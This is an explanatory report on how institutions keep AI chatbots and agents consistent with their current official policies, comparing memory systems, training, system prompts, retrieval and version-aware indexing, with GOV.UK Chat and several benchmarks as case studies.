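Developers of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, have to decide what happens to old information when new information arrives. Many memory systems for agents come from chat assistants, where one person talks about their own life and a later statement can safely replace an earlier one. In *Mem++*, Yehia, Abdelkareem and colleagues (2026) argue that organizations are different. A company may set a policy in spring, revise it in summer and drop it in autumn. Each decision produces a new document, and the old ones remain. The newest document may also be only a proposal, but a system that always overwrites old information would treat it as the decision.

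Their system, Mem++, stores every document whole, with its date and, where known, its author. No language model summarizes anything on the way in. When a question specifies a past date, Mem++ first excludes every document dated later. It then ranks the remaining documents in separate lists, by shared keywords, by author label and by similarity of meaning, and combines the lists with this formula:

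score = sum over the lists of weight ÷ (60 + rank)

Ranks start at zero. In the organizational test, the list for meaning has a weight of 4 and the others have a weight of 1, so a document that comes first for meaning and third for keywords scores 4/60 + 1/62, or about 0.083. The language model that writes the answer receives the highest-scoring documents with their dates and has to work out which version applies.

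Mem++ also has an optional step that groups similar documents, uses a language model to check whether they conflict, and labels the older ones as superseded without deleting them. Yehia and colleagues left this step off in their main tests. When they turned it on, the score fell from 57.0 to 55.6, a difference small enough to be noise. This is unsurprising, because the search step ignores the labels.

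The main test was OrgMemBench, a benchmark by Jack Gardner built around one fictional organization. The version used has 73 questions and 443 dated documents covering 18 months, and it gives partial credit for incomplete answers. The table shows scores out of 100, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini writing the answers. RAG (retrieval-augmented generation) is grounding that uses a search step. Mem0 extracts facts and can overwrite old ones, Zep stores facts with the period when they were true, and A-Mem keeps linked notes that it can revise.

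| System | All questions (73) | Superseded decisions (15) | Questions with a past date (15) | Contradictions (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem++ | 57.6 | 67.7 | 83.0 | 47.2 |
| RAG | 55.0 | 66.1 | 40.9 | 75.4 |
| A-Mem | 44.5 | 58.3 | 36.5 | 43.5 |
| Zep | 41.0 | 31.4 | 76.8 | 43.3 |
| Mem0 | 36.9 | 40.8 | 25.1 | 52.8 |

Mem++ beat the best conversational memory system by 13.1 points, which supports keeping whole documents. Its lead over plain RAG comes entirely from the 15 questions that specify a past date. On the other 58, RAG averages about 59 and Mem++ about 51, based on the category scores. RAG also leads on those 58 questions when the older GPT-4o mini writes the answers, by about two points. Most of an AI representative's customers want to know the current rule, and for them this test gives no reason to prefer Mem++.

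The model scored only 17.8 when given the entire record. Yehia and colleagues interpret this as evidence that having every document is not enough to determine which version is current. But the benchmark passes on only the first 40,000 characters of retrieved text, and if that limit applied here, the model received only a small part of the record. No system scored above 23 on questions about the chain of reasons behind a decision, which an institution would need in order to explain why its position changed.

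Kirchdorfer, Rebmann and colleagues (2026), in *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution*, take the opposite approach and break documents up before anyone asks a question. Their system at the software company SAP Signavio extracts "process atoms", each containing one rule, when it applies, its purpose and a reference to its source. One atom might state that every purchase request needs a cost center, the code for the department that pays. Software compares each proposed atom with the existing ones, and a human expert accepts, edits or rejects it. All the company's agents use the same atoms, so if the company lowers the price difference it tolerates on an invoice from €250 to €100, staff should only have to change the rule once.

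The test was tiny, with nine invented PDF documents containing 11 purchasing rules, and ten employee requests, each run four times. With the atoms, the agent made the right decision in 88% of runs using GPT-4.1 and 95% using Claude Sonnet 4.5. With RAG, it was right in 70% and 80%, a difference of six or seven runs out of 40 for each model. The RAG agent approved an order for notebooks without a cost center because its search missed the rule requiring one, which was in a finance policy unrelated to notebooks. Most of the atom system's errors were refusals of legitimate requests, which the researchers traced to an atom whose scope was too broad.

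Process atoms resemble the five-field record of an official position, except that their core fields include no start or end date. The test provides some evidence that short, reviewed rules help an agent follow policy. Because the rules stayed the same throughout, it provides no evidence about whether they help the agent keep up when policy changes.

### Deleting old positions or keeping them

The simplest way to stop an AI representative from quoting a superseded position is to delete the document that states it, because a search step cannot return a document that no longer exists. Deletion also means the model doesn't have to choose between versions, a choice Mem++ leaves entirely to the model.

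An institution that deletes its old rules can no longer say what its position was on a past date. A customer who kept a screenshot would then have a better record of the shop's policy than the shop itself. That matters in a dispute like Moffatt's, and also in ordinary service. If the shop deleted the 60-day rule on 1 March, its chatbot would be wrong about the coat bought on 20 February and every other recent purchase.

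Keeping everything creates the opposite problem. The date filter in Mem++ removes documents written after the date in question, which is why it does well on questions about the past. For a question about today it removes nothing, and the superseded policy competes with the current one. (Whether search can tell them apart is a question for a later section.) A filter that works for the present as well needs both dates from the record:

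starting date ≤ relevant date < end date

For the coat, the relevant date is the date of purchase, not today's.

A reasonable compromise is to keep every position in a dated archive but let the AI representative search only those that still apply to someone. This is close to what Kluge and Gronau recommend for people, since it prevents recall without erasing anything. The shop's 60-day rule would stay in the chatbot's knowledge base, labelled as covering purchases before 1 March, until 29 April, when the last February purchases reach day 60. It would then move to the archive, where staff could still consult it in a dispute. Neither Yehia and colleagues nor Kirchdorfer and colleagues tested this arrangement. It also depends on somebody entering the end date on the day the shop adopts the new rule, because a review once or twice a year, like the one in Los Angeles, would come too late.

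## How does an official position reach an AI representative?

Once the shop has recorded its 30-day returns rule, with a scope and a starting date, it has to get the rule to the language model that writes the chatbot's answers. The shop can train the model on the rule, write the rule into the system prompt, or store it where a search step will find it when a customer asks. It can also give the model compiled notes, which are a short, organized summary of the current rules that the model reads instead of the original documents.

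| Route | What the shop does when the rule changes | When the change takes effect | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Prepares new examples and trains the model again | After the next round of training | The model does not adapt to the new rule |
| System prompt | Edits the instructions | From the next conversation | The model misapplies long or intricate instructions |
| Retrieval | Updates the document in the knowledge base | Once the search index has the new text | The search misses the right passage |
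| Compiled notes | Rewrites the summary | Once the new summary is in place | The summary omits a condition or goes out of date |

Many AI representatives combine these routes. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, retrieves official guidance for each question and has a system prompt with instructions for using it.

### Training the model on the policy

Training stores a policy in the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. According to the survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), this has the advantage of letting the model recall the policy immediately, without looking it up. But the shop has no document to correct when the policy changes.

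An AI representative can give outdated answers when its model was trained before an official position changed. On 2 April 2024 the World Health Organization launched S.A.R.A.H., an animated assistant that answers health questions in eight languages. *WHO unveiled a new AI-powered chatbot to provide basic health information* (Nix, 2024) reports that it ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in September 2021. Asked whether the US regulator had approved the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab, S.A.R.A.H. said the drug was still in clinical trials. The regulator had approved it in January 2023, more than a year before the launch. The WHO had also programmed S.A.R.A.H. not to discuss specific drugs, so it should not have answered.

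The WHO claimed that S.A.R.A.H. had learned from the latest information from the agency and its partners, according to Quartz. When asked whether hepatitis deaths were increasing, S.A.R.A.H. gave no details from a recent WHO report until the user prompted it again to check the agency's website. The WHO's claim may therefore be partly true, since S.A.R.A.H. apparently had some access to newer material but did not use it the first time. The hepatitis answer matters more here than the one about lecanemab because it concerned the WHO's own report rather than another body's drug approval.

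General-purpose chatbots have a similar weakness when asked about an institution's rules. The Open Data Institute, a British research organization, put more than 22,000 prompts about public services to several models and compared the answers with official sources. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that many answers were correct, but the models rarely indicated that they lacked an answer. One model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrongly stated that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order. Accuracy fell when the researchers made the models answer more concisely. The Open Data Institute interprets this as a sign that the models do not prioritize government information over other sources.

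A company could avoid some of this by training a model on its own policy. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this approach, which they call policy internalization, in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, mainly to reduce computation. Some business policies already take up about 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a model that gets its policy from the prompt has to process all of them for every request. After internalization, the prompt contains only an identifier for the policy, and the model has to recall the policy's contents.

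The researchers generated artificial policies and tasks. For each task, the model had to look up records, calculate several values according to the policy and submit them. It succeeded only if every action was correct. The simpler of two training methods, plain fine-tuning, used 1,000 to 30,000 worked examples. The researchers' own method added an earlier stage of training on paraphrases of the policy, questions and answers about it, and simulated cases. A single policy could require up to 125,000 simulated cases.

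Training taught the models the policy. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, succeeded on only 1% of the tasks with the most deeply nested rules when the policy was in its prompt. After training with the new method, it succeeded on 85% without the policy in its prompt. The stronger Qwen3-32B did slightly worse after training than with the policy in its prompt.

Liu and colleagues then changed the policy. In the override test, the prompt described which parts of the policy had changed, and the model had to combine them with the parts it remembered. In the substitution test, the prompt contained a complete new policy. The table shows Qwen3-32B's best score across all amounts of training tested.

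| Task | Policy in the prompt, no training | Plain fine-tuning | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 53% | 36% | 47% |
| Parts of the policy changed | 53% | 0% | 25% |
| Whole policy replaced | 53% | 2% | 8% |

The last row is the most worrying for an institution that changes its positions, because training on the old policy made the model much worse at following a new one. The trained model succeeded on at most 8% of tasks, even though it had the complete new policy in its prompt, just as the untrained model did.

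The scores count successes without recording types of error, so they do not show that the model was still applying the old rules. After plain fine-tuning, the model also scored zero on questions about the policy it had learned, so it may have become unable to do anything except the tasks in its training examples. However, its general ability to follow instructions did not decline. Liu and colleagues suggest that memorizing a policy makes the model rigid. When they left out the simulated cases, the override score rose from 25% to 27%. They ran each experiment only once.

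They also did not retrain the model on the changed policy, as a company presumably would. Their results are therefore most relevant to the period before retraining, when the operator tries to correct the model with a note in the prompt. A shop that changed its returns period on 1 March could rely on such a note for weeks. Training seems better suited to things that rarely change, such as tone or the steps for checking a customer's identity, than to prices and deadlines.

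### Writing the policy into the system prompt

Editing the system prompt is much faster. The shop replaces one sentence, and every new conversation starts with the new rule. The model also receives every rule each time, so it doesn't depend on a search that might miss one. The model still has to pick out the relevant rule and apply it correctly.

Nested conditions make this difficult. τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, has a baggage rule of this kind. The number of free bags depends on both the passenger's membership level and the cabin, which gives nine combinations, and each extra bag costs $50. In their artificial policies, Liu and colleagues varied how many levels of if-then conditions the model had to work through. These are the success rates with five types of task and the whole policy in the prompt:

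| Levels of conditions | Qwen3-32B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 75% |
| 2 | 62% | 35% |
| 3 | 53% | 6% |

Adding tasks lowered the success rate less. With one level of conditions, Qwen3-32B's rate fell only from 83% to 71% as the number of tasks and the number of values to calculate in each rose from three to 12. Both models are now well behind the best ones, which would probably score higher. But the results suggest that an operator should worry about a policy's complexity as well as its length. A rule like "Refund within 30 days, with receipt" is easy to put in a system prompt, but a tax code is not, and thousands of pages of government guidance would not fit.

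### Supplying compiled notes

Compiled notes can condense a large set of policies enough to fit in the prompt. A person or a language model reads the documents, works out which rules are in force and summarizes them. The process atoms in SAP Signavio's system are one version of such notes. The model that answers customers then doesn't have to choose between old and new documents.

The notes are also another copy of the position, so somebody has to update them whenever the original changes. The Los Angeles colleges' library of frequently asked questions went out of date because this wasn't done.

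Rules can also disappear when a model compiles the notes. As part of their training method, Liu and colleagues had Qwen3-32B extract the statements in τ-bench's policies and sort them by type, then compared the results with their own labels. It identified all the complex conditional rules but only 60% of the plain facts and 55% of the rules on how to behave. If the shop's notes kept the 30-day limit but lost the words "with receipt", the chatbot would mislead customers even if it followed the notes perfectly. A reviewer could catch such an omission, though only by comparing the notes with the original. (How notes perform when policies keep changing is a matter for a later section.)

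### Retrieving the position: GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat is an unusually well-documented example of retrieval. The Government Digital Service, which runs the GOV.UK website, built the first prototype in 2023. Matthew Gregory, the lead data scientist, told readers in replies to the service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) that his team had not trained a model and that retrieval suited content that changes every day.

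One such change was to the fee for registering a British company, which has been £100 online and £124 by post since 1 February 2026. In *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT*, Broome (2026) quotes officials at the Department for Business and Trade describing a Google AI summary that gives £13 and £40 instead. Before GOV.UK Chat can give the new fee, the page that states it has to pass through several steps.

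Before anyone asks a question, the system filters pages by their metadata (labels such as document type). This removes pages that are unsuitable for a chatbot or likely to contain personal data, and gives priority to authoritative, up-to-date sources. In October 2025 the filter reduced more than 700,000 pages to about 100,000, according to the official technical record, the Government Digital Service's *DSIT*. The filter also limits what the chatbot can answer. For example, Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) notes that the chatbot does not draw on the manuals of HMRC, the tax authority.

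Next, the system splits each page into passages by heading. The 2023 experiment used whole pages, and some were too long for the model. The 100,000 pages now produce roughly 700,000 passages, each stored with the page's description and the headings above it. A passage reading "The fee is £100" would be useless without the heading that identifies the fee. Headings also often give a rule's scope, so without them the system could apply the rule to the wrong people.

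Each time an editor publishes or updates a page, GOV.UK's publishing software sends the new version to the search index, so nobody has to tell the chatbot's developers that the company fee has changed. The chatbot can use the new fee as soon as the index has processed the page, provided the editor has updated every page that mentions the fee.

The system first rejects messages containing phone numbers, email addresses or card numbers, and a separate filter blocks inappropriate requests. A language model then classifies the question. The chatbot responds to greetings with a greeting, explains that it can't give advice if asked for it, and asks for clarification if a question is ambiguous. Only questions that GOV.UK guidance might answer go on to the search.

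The search is semantic, meaning that it looks for similar meaning and not just shared words. An embedding model converts every passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists, and converts the question in the same way. The search returns the passages closest to the question. A common measure of closeness treats each list as a direction in space and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

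similarity = (q · p) ÷ (|q| × |p|)

Here q is the list for the question and p is the list for the passage. The result is 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction. Someone who asks what it costs to "start a firm" can therefore find a page about incorporation. But the formula doesn't include dates, so a passage with last year's fee may score as high as one with this year's, which the next section examines.

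The system then re-ranks the results. According to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), staff reviewed all the document types on GOV.UK and weighted them so that more current and relevant content ranks higher. This can help a maintained guide outrank an old announcement. The description does not mention checking each rule's start and end dates, which would be necessary to tell which of two guides with different fees applies.

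The highest-ranked passages go to the model that writes the answer, which was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in the version tested in 2025. Its system prompt tells it to use only GOV.UK guidance and to ignore its trained knowledge. The model still has that knowledge, however, and Gregory wrote that the prompt in the first experiment made the system rely "mainly" on the supplied pages. If the guidance covers only part of a question, the model gives a partial answer. It also links to the pages it used.

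Before the user sees the answer, a language model checks it for advice, language, tone and quality. The technical record does not list comparing the answer with the retrieved passages as part of this check, so a well-written answer that omits a condition in those passages could pass.

An old answer can also return through earlier messages in the conversation. GOV.UK Chat uses these messages as context, and the official guidance *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) advises users to clear their chats before starting a new subject. The app keeps conversations for 90 days. If a fee changes during that time and the user reopens the chat, the model may receive the old fee along with the updated page.

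### What the pilots measured

The Government Digital Service ran two public pilots of GOV.UK Chat. In the first, 10,136 people asked a web version 23,838 questions. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions over four weeks in the GOV.UK app. Accuracy rose from 76% on the earliest benchmark to 90% on the latest, according to the service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

Subject experts and automated tools assessed the answers, rating an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards of published GOV.UK content. The 10% of answers that failed were not all false. Many covered only part of a question, but an incomplete answer can also mislead.

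The rise cannot be credited to better retrieval alone, because the team changed the prompts and the model as well as the search and the way pages are split. It moved from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to Anthropic's Claude, and attributes part of the rise to advances in the underlying models. It says that GOV.UK Chat scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on government questions, but does not publish those assistants' scores.

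GOV.UK Chat answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure applies to the questions it answered, it answered about 79% of in-scope questions accurately (0.88 × 0.90), gave wrong or incomplete answers to about 9%, and gave no answer to 12%. For an institution worried about contradicting itself, the wrong or incomplete answers matter much more than the unanswered questions, because a user who gets no answer can still look for the page.

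The chatbot became available to all users of the app on 26 March 2026 without publicity. By the official launch on 14 May, it had handled more than 15,000 questions and performed as well as in the pilot, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). If all those questions were in scope, around 1,300 of the answers had something wrong or missing. That number could grow quickly, because the app had 563,000 registered users in May, according to Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026).

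### Independent tests since the launch

Outside testers have concentrated on tax. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group asked the chatbot common tax questions in May 2026 and published examples in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). The chatbot answered a question about £5,000 of bank interest well, giving the £10,000 threshold for registering and mentioning other reasons someone might need to file a return. But it told a user giving a house to a sister that no capital gains tax would be due. Tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so tax may be due.

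Another answer was right only if the person had little or no other taxable income, an assumption the chatbot didn't state. The tester specified a pension of £33,000 and asked about repaying the winter fuel payment, a heating subsidy. The chatbot's answer began with "No". But the £35,000 threshold applies to total taxable income, so someone with that pension and £3,000 of other taxable income would have to repay. The chatbot then suggested checking the threshold, but a reader might have stopped before reaching that advice.

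The consumer organization Which? found that the chatbot would not explain how to reduce inheritance tax. On one attempt, its final check blocked the answer as possibly "unclear or misleading". Which? also found that the chatbot's answer to a question about tax on rental income was correct but left out the Making Tax Digital rules. Since April 2026, these rules have required landlords and self-employed people with income above £50,000 to use a new reporting system.

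The Times reported similar problems from tests by the tax expert Dan Neidle, according to Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026). One question concerned a parent whose income was about to rise from £99,000 to £100,000. The chatbot reportedly replied that the parent would still qualify for tax-free childcare because no upper income limit affected them at that level. Public Sector Network's *The model is not the service* points out that parents lose eligibility when their adjusted net income goes above £100,000. The parent could still qualify at exactly £100,000, so the conclusion may have been right, but the explanation was dangerous because a parent who believed it could lose the benefit with the next small pay rise.

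LITRG found lower accuracy on tax questions than the official figure of 90%, but says its sample was much smaller. None of these tests is large enough to estimate an error rate, and journalists and tax specialists tend to pick questions with awkward exceptions. The tests do show that a chatbot confined to official guidance can still misstate it.

The user usually bears the cost of such an error. According to Which?, taxpayers still owe the correct amount and may face penalties. HMRC may be bound by its own wrong advice if it was reasonable to rely on it and enforcing the law would be extremely unfair. That is hard to argue when the app repeatedly tells users to check the linked pages, although Air Canada lost its case after arguing that its customer could have checked the website. In August 2026, the Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* still called the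 chatbot experimental and described a "small, unavoidable risk of inaccuracy". In the first experiment, some users had dismissed such risks because they trusted the GOV.UK name.

### The route as a chain

For retrieval to produce a consistent answer, somebody must have written the position down correctly, the search must find the current page, and the model must follow it. The probability that all three happen is a product of conditional probabilities:

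P(consistent) = P(written) × P(found, given written) × P(followed, given written and found)

Suppose the position is in the knowledge base 99% of the time, the search finds it in 95% of those cases, and the model follows it in 95% of the cases where the search succeeds. About 89% of answers would then follow the position (0.99 × 0.95 × 0.95). Roughly one answer in nine would fail, even though no single step fails more than one time in 20. These figures are illustrative, and their closeness to GOV.UK Chat's 90% accuracy score is a coincidence.

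With these numbers, perfect documents would raise the result only from 0.89 to 0.90, while a perfect search would raise it to 0.94. An institution with neglected documents would have different priorities. If only 80% of its positions were written down correctly, the result would be 0.72, and no improvement to the search or the model could raise it above 0.80.

Questions that depend on several pages are harder to answer correctly. Suppose an answer about rental income needs three separate passages, and the search finds each one 95% of the time, independently of the others. It then finds all three 86% of the time, and the chance that the whole chain works falls to about 81%. This may be one reason testers who ask about exceptions find more errors than the overall average would suggest.

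The true rate of correct answers may be slightly higher than the formula's product, because an answer can be right even when a step fails. For example, the search may miss the page, but the model's trained knowledge happens to be current. The probabilities also have to come from the same set of questions, because a page that is hard to find may also be hard to follow. Multiplying a search score from one test by a model's score from another would hide this.

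The other routes involve different steps. Putting every rule in the system prompt removes the search step, but the model is less likely to follow the right rule when the prompt is long and intricate. Compiled notes short enough to fit in the prompt also remove the search, but the summarizing may lose the rule. With training, the model has to recall the rule instead of finding it, and the override test suggests that both recalling and following can suffer when the rule changes.

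An accuracy score for finished answers does not show which step failed, but an operator's logs can. When Which? asked GOV.UK Chat directly about Making Tax Digital, the chatbot explained the thresholds and dates in detail. The new rule was therefore in the knowledge base when the chatbot omitted it from the answer about rent. If the search retrieved the passage for the rent question, the model left the rule out. Otherwise, the search missed it, and a better model would not have helped.

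## Can a retrieval system tell the current position from the one it replaced?

An institution's new position usually covers the same subject as the old one in almost the same words, so a semantic search matches both versions to a question almost equally well. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, 2026) gives the example of a policy amended from 30 days to 60. A customer who asks "How long do I have to return a jumper?" mentions no number, so the question doesn't favour either version.

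The cosine formula shows how small the difference can be. If every list of numbers has length 1, the gap between the two scores is

gap = (q · new) − (q · old) = q · (new − old)

Here q, new and old are the lists for the question, the new version of the policy and the old version. If the cosine between the two versions is 0.98, the length of (new − old) is √(2 − 2 × 0.98) = 0.2, and the gap between their scores cannot exceed that. It will usually be much smaller, because the change from 30 to 60 has little to do with the subject of the question. If the old policy scores 0.71 and the new one 0.70, the old policy ranks first for reasons unrelated to which one is in force, and another customer's wording could reverse the order.

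*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) measured how similar old and new facts look to an embedding model. The average similarity was 0.81 for pairs in which the second statement changed a value in the first, such as a port number, and 0.80 for pairs in which it only reworded the first. The groups were small, with 22 and 32 pairs, and Yadav's company develops a rival to plain RAG. But the result is unsurprising, since changing a number alters a sentence less than rewording it does. A system therefore can't use similarity alone to recognize that a new document corrects an old one.

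Xu tested the consequences on invented company policies, using four successive versions of each policy on 60 topics, such as parental leave and backup retention. For questions about the current rule, plain search ranked an outdated version first in 21 of 60 cases. For questions about the rule on a past date, it ranked the right version first in only 1 of 60. These rates are only a rough guide, because the search compared words instead of embeddings and real policies are less uniform than these.

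*ContextNest* (2026) points out that plain RAG has no built-in version control, but operators can add it. The simplest way is to tell the system to prefer the newest page.

### Storage dates and periods of validity

"Newest" can refer to two dates. Database designers distinguish valid time, the period during which a fact is true, from transaction time, when somebody recorded it. The start and end dates in the five-field record of an official position give its valid time. The "last updated" date on a web page is a transaction time, and it is often the only date a search system has.

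Suppose the shop publishes its 30-day rule on 10 February, for purchases made from 1 March. It keeps the 60-day page online for earlier purchases, and on 20 March an employee corrects a phone number on that page.

| Date of question | Coat bought on | Returns period on the newest page | Returns period that applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 February | 14 February | 30 days | 60 days |
| 5 March | 20 February | 30 days | 60 days |
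| 5 March | 3 March | 30 days | 30 days |
| 21 March | 3 March | 60 days | 30 days |

The newest page gives the right answer in only one of the four cases. A model might get the other three right if each page stated which purchases it covered and the search found both pages. But an instruction to follow the newest page would still push the model towards the wrong answer in those three cases.

Many systems build a preference for recent documents into the ranking. One of the formulas Xu tested is

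score = 0.6 × similarity + 0.4 × time score

The time score halves with every 30 days of a document's age, and drops to 0.05 outside the period in which the document applies. With this formula, the search ranked an outdated version first for only four of the 60 questions about current rules, down from 21. But correct results rose only from 30 to 36, because the search more often returned some other wrong document. For questions about past dates, correct results rose from one to 43.

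The halving also lowers the scores of older policies that are still in force. A policy that took effect 90 days ago has a time score of 0.125, while an employee's chat message from five days ago has about 0.89. Policies often stay in force for years, and their age is no reason to trust them less. The validity period avoids this problem, but somebody has to record it.

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) also tested a ranking method that favours recent documents. Each test set had one current and two outdated documents about medicine or law. With accurate dates, outdated documents turned a model's correct answers into wrong ones 4.6 to 10 percentage points less often. Without dates the benefit was small, and incorrect dates could move outdated documents up the ranking.

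A document's date also doesn't show when its rule ended. In 2024 the US Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision overruled *Chevron*, which for four decades had required courts to defer to federal agencies. A 2010 opinion that applies *Chevron* has the same text and date as before. It is still a good source on the law in 2010, but it is now a bad source on current law.

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether models can tell a current recommendation from the one it replaced, using 50 real changes for which official sources showed when the old recommendation stopped applying. Each model received the same old document and question twice, and was told that the current date was before the change in one case and after it in the other. Each time, it chose between the old answer and the new one. Changing the date had only a modest effect on the models' choices.

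The researchers then added one fact to the prompt, the date when the old recommendation stopped applying. With that date, Qwen2.5-72B switched from the old answer to the new one in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B switched in 47 cases when a sentence gave the end date and in all 50 when a small table did. Smaller models from the same two families improved less.

Ahmed and colleagues interpret this as a gap between having dates and using them, but part of the gap comes from missing information. A document from 2015 and a question from 2024 don't show whether the rule changed in between, so a model given only dates has to rely on what its training data included about the rule's history. That data might include the Supreme Court overruling *Chevron* in 2024, but it can't include a shop shortening its returns period last week. An institution therefore has to supply the end dates for its own rules.

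### Building versions into the index

VersionRAG (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) is a retrieval system that tracks which version of a document each passage comes from. It organizes the documents as a graph, a network of linked records, with five levels. Categories contain documents, documents contain versions in order, and versions contain passages. The fifth level records the changes between consecutive versions. The system takes these changes from published release notes where they exist. Otherwise, it compares those versions line by line, and a language model describes each difference.

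When a question arrives, a language model first sorts it into one of three types and picks out any document or version it names:

- For a question about content, the system runs an ordinary similarity search. If the question names a version, the search covers only passages from that version.
- For a question about which versions exist, it reads the answer from the graph.
- For a question about what changed, it searches the records of changes.

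The original test set had 100 questions about 34 files of software documentation, which were release notes for Apache Spark and Bootstrap and reference pages for two parts of Node.js. With the model DeepSeek-R1 70B, VersionRAG answered 90% correctly and plain RAG 58%. GraphRAG, which links the people, things and concepts mentioned in documents but does not track versions, scored 64%.

The published percentages also allow a breakdown by type of question:

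| Question about | Questions | Plain RAG correct | VersionRAG correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content, with no version named | 40 | 35 | 36 |
| Content of a named version | 20 | 11 | 20 |
| Which versions exist | 20 | 7 | 20 |
| What changed between versions | 20 | 5 | 14 |

VersionRAG's advantage comes almost entirely from questions that name a version or ask about versions. A programmer may well name a version, such as Node.js 20.19.0, but a customer asking about a shop's returns period does not, so VersionRAG would not narrow the search. To benefit, the shop would have to add the version itself, for example by looking up the date of purchase and selecting the rule that covers it. VersionRAG doesn't do this, and it can't translate calendar dates into software versions.

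Huwiler and colleagues have since revised the paper, with newer models and 869 questions about software. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, VersionRAG scored 94.4% and plain RAG scored 40.5%. A much simpler system with no graph, which labels each passage with its document and version and filters on those labels, scored 85.5%. An operator can therefore get most of the improvement from accurate labels and a filter, which ordinary search software can provide.

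The graph helps mainly with questions about change. For example, a reporter might ask the shop when it shortened its returns period. The old page lists 60 days and the new page lists 30, but neither gives the date of the change. On questions of this kind, GPT-5.4 mini scored 86% with the records of changes and 59% without them.

Deleting old versions makes it harder to tell exactly when a position changed. When the researchers kept only 26% of the versions, the share of answers on these questions that named the exact version in which a change occurred fell from 82% to 20%. But 85% of answers still placed the change correctly between two surviving versions. The shop could then tell the reporter that it changed the rule between two dated pages, but not exactly when.

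The revised paper also covers British legislation, which is closer to an institution's policies than software documentation is. VersionRAG scored between 68% and 75%, depending on the model, and plain RAG between 21% and 26%. No legal practitioner reviewed the questions or the reference answers. Huwiler and colleagues also don't cover the dates on which provisions come into force, which they leave to future work. This is a serious omission for an AI representative, because the text of a law can change months before the change takes effect.

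VersionRAG also assumes that each document has a single line of versions, each replacing the one before. Institutions often have several rules on the same subject in force at once, such as different returns periods for members and non-members, or for two countries. It is easy to add a label for membership or country to the filter, but VersionRAG's records of changes only cover differences between successive versions, so they can't be used to answer how the members' rule differs from the standard one.

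### When old and new passages arrive together

Without a filter, the model that writes the answer often receives both the current and the outdated version. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for this situation, built from monthly copies of Wikipedia. Software found sentences that had changed between copies, and language models turned the factual changes into questions, each with a current and an outdated answer. The benchmark has 96,124 questions, and the researchers used 10,000 of them in their tests.

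The models' prompt contained the current date, the date each document was last modified, and an instruction to prioritize the most current information. The search engine also ranked older documents lower. Even so, when the search found the current passage, adding an outdated one cut performance by at least 20%. When the search found only outdated passages, the models did worse than with no relevant passage at all, because they gave confident wrong answers instead of declining to answer.

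Models gain one point for a correct answer, lose one for a wrong answer and get none for saying they don't know. Llama-3.1-70B, the best of the three models in the main comparison, scored 51.7 out of 100. It could have got that score with about 70% of questions right, 18% wrong and 12% unanswered, so the score does not mean that half its answers were wrong.

In Yadav's tests, the models were given no dates. The old and new statements differed in only one value, such as a configuration setting, and only the order in which the system had stored them showed which was current. A model with seven billion parameters, small by current standards, gave the old value in 5% to 30% of cases, depending on the type of fact, when it was allowed to decline, and in 15% to 40% when it had to answer. The rate was lowest for software version numbers, where the model could guess that the higher number was newer.

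Yadav's system, MemStrata, cut these errors to between 0% and 3%. If a new statement gives a different value for the same property of the same thing, MemStrata marks the old statement as expired and leaves it out of later searches. The test suited this method, because each fact was a single value in a fixed sentence and the latest statement was always the current one. That would not be true of a returns rule stored in February but effective from March, because the older rule would still apply until then.

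Outdated text is only one reason passages conflict. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) collected 458 questions with Google search results. Trained annotators classified how the results for each question disagreed. The researchers defined how a good answer should handle each type of conflict and measured how often models did so. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash in its reasoning mode.

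| Type of conflict | Questions | Appropriate answer | Ordinary prompt | Model told the type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 161 | State the answer plainly | 78.4% | 90.1% |
| Complementary information | 115 | Combine the partial answers | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Conflicting opinions or findings | 115 | Describe the disagreement neutrally | 36.2% | 87.9% |
| Outdated information (62) or misinformation (5) | 67 | Give the current, correct answer | 74.2% | 80.3% |

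Telling the models the type of conflict raised their share of appropriate answers by 24 percentage points on average. For Gemini, most of the gain came from questions on which sources genuinely disagree. On questions involving outdated information and misinformation, the gain was six points, or about four questions. The share of Gemini's answers that contained the correct fact, where there was one, hardly changed (90.8% before and 89.9% after). Telling the models the type of conflict therefore improved how they presented answers much more than which facts they chose.

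Cattan and colleagues found that models often hedged on outdated information by mentioning several possible answers. An institution's chatbot that replied "The returns period is 30 or 60 days, depending on the source" would include the correct rule but leave the customer unsure which period applies. In practice, the model would also have to identify the type of conflict itself, and the best model classified only 65% of the questions correctly. When models used their own classification, the average gain fell to nine points.

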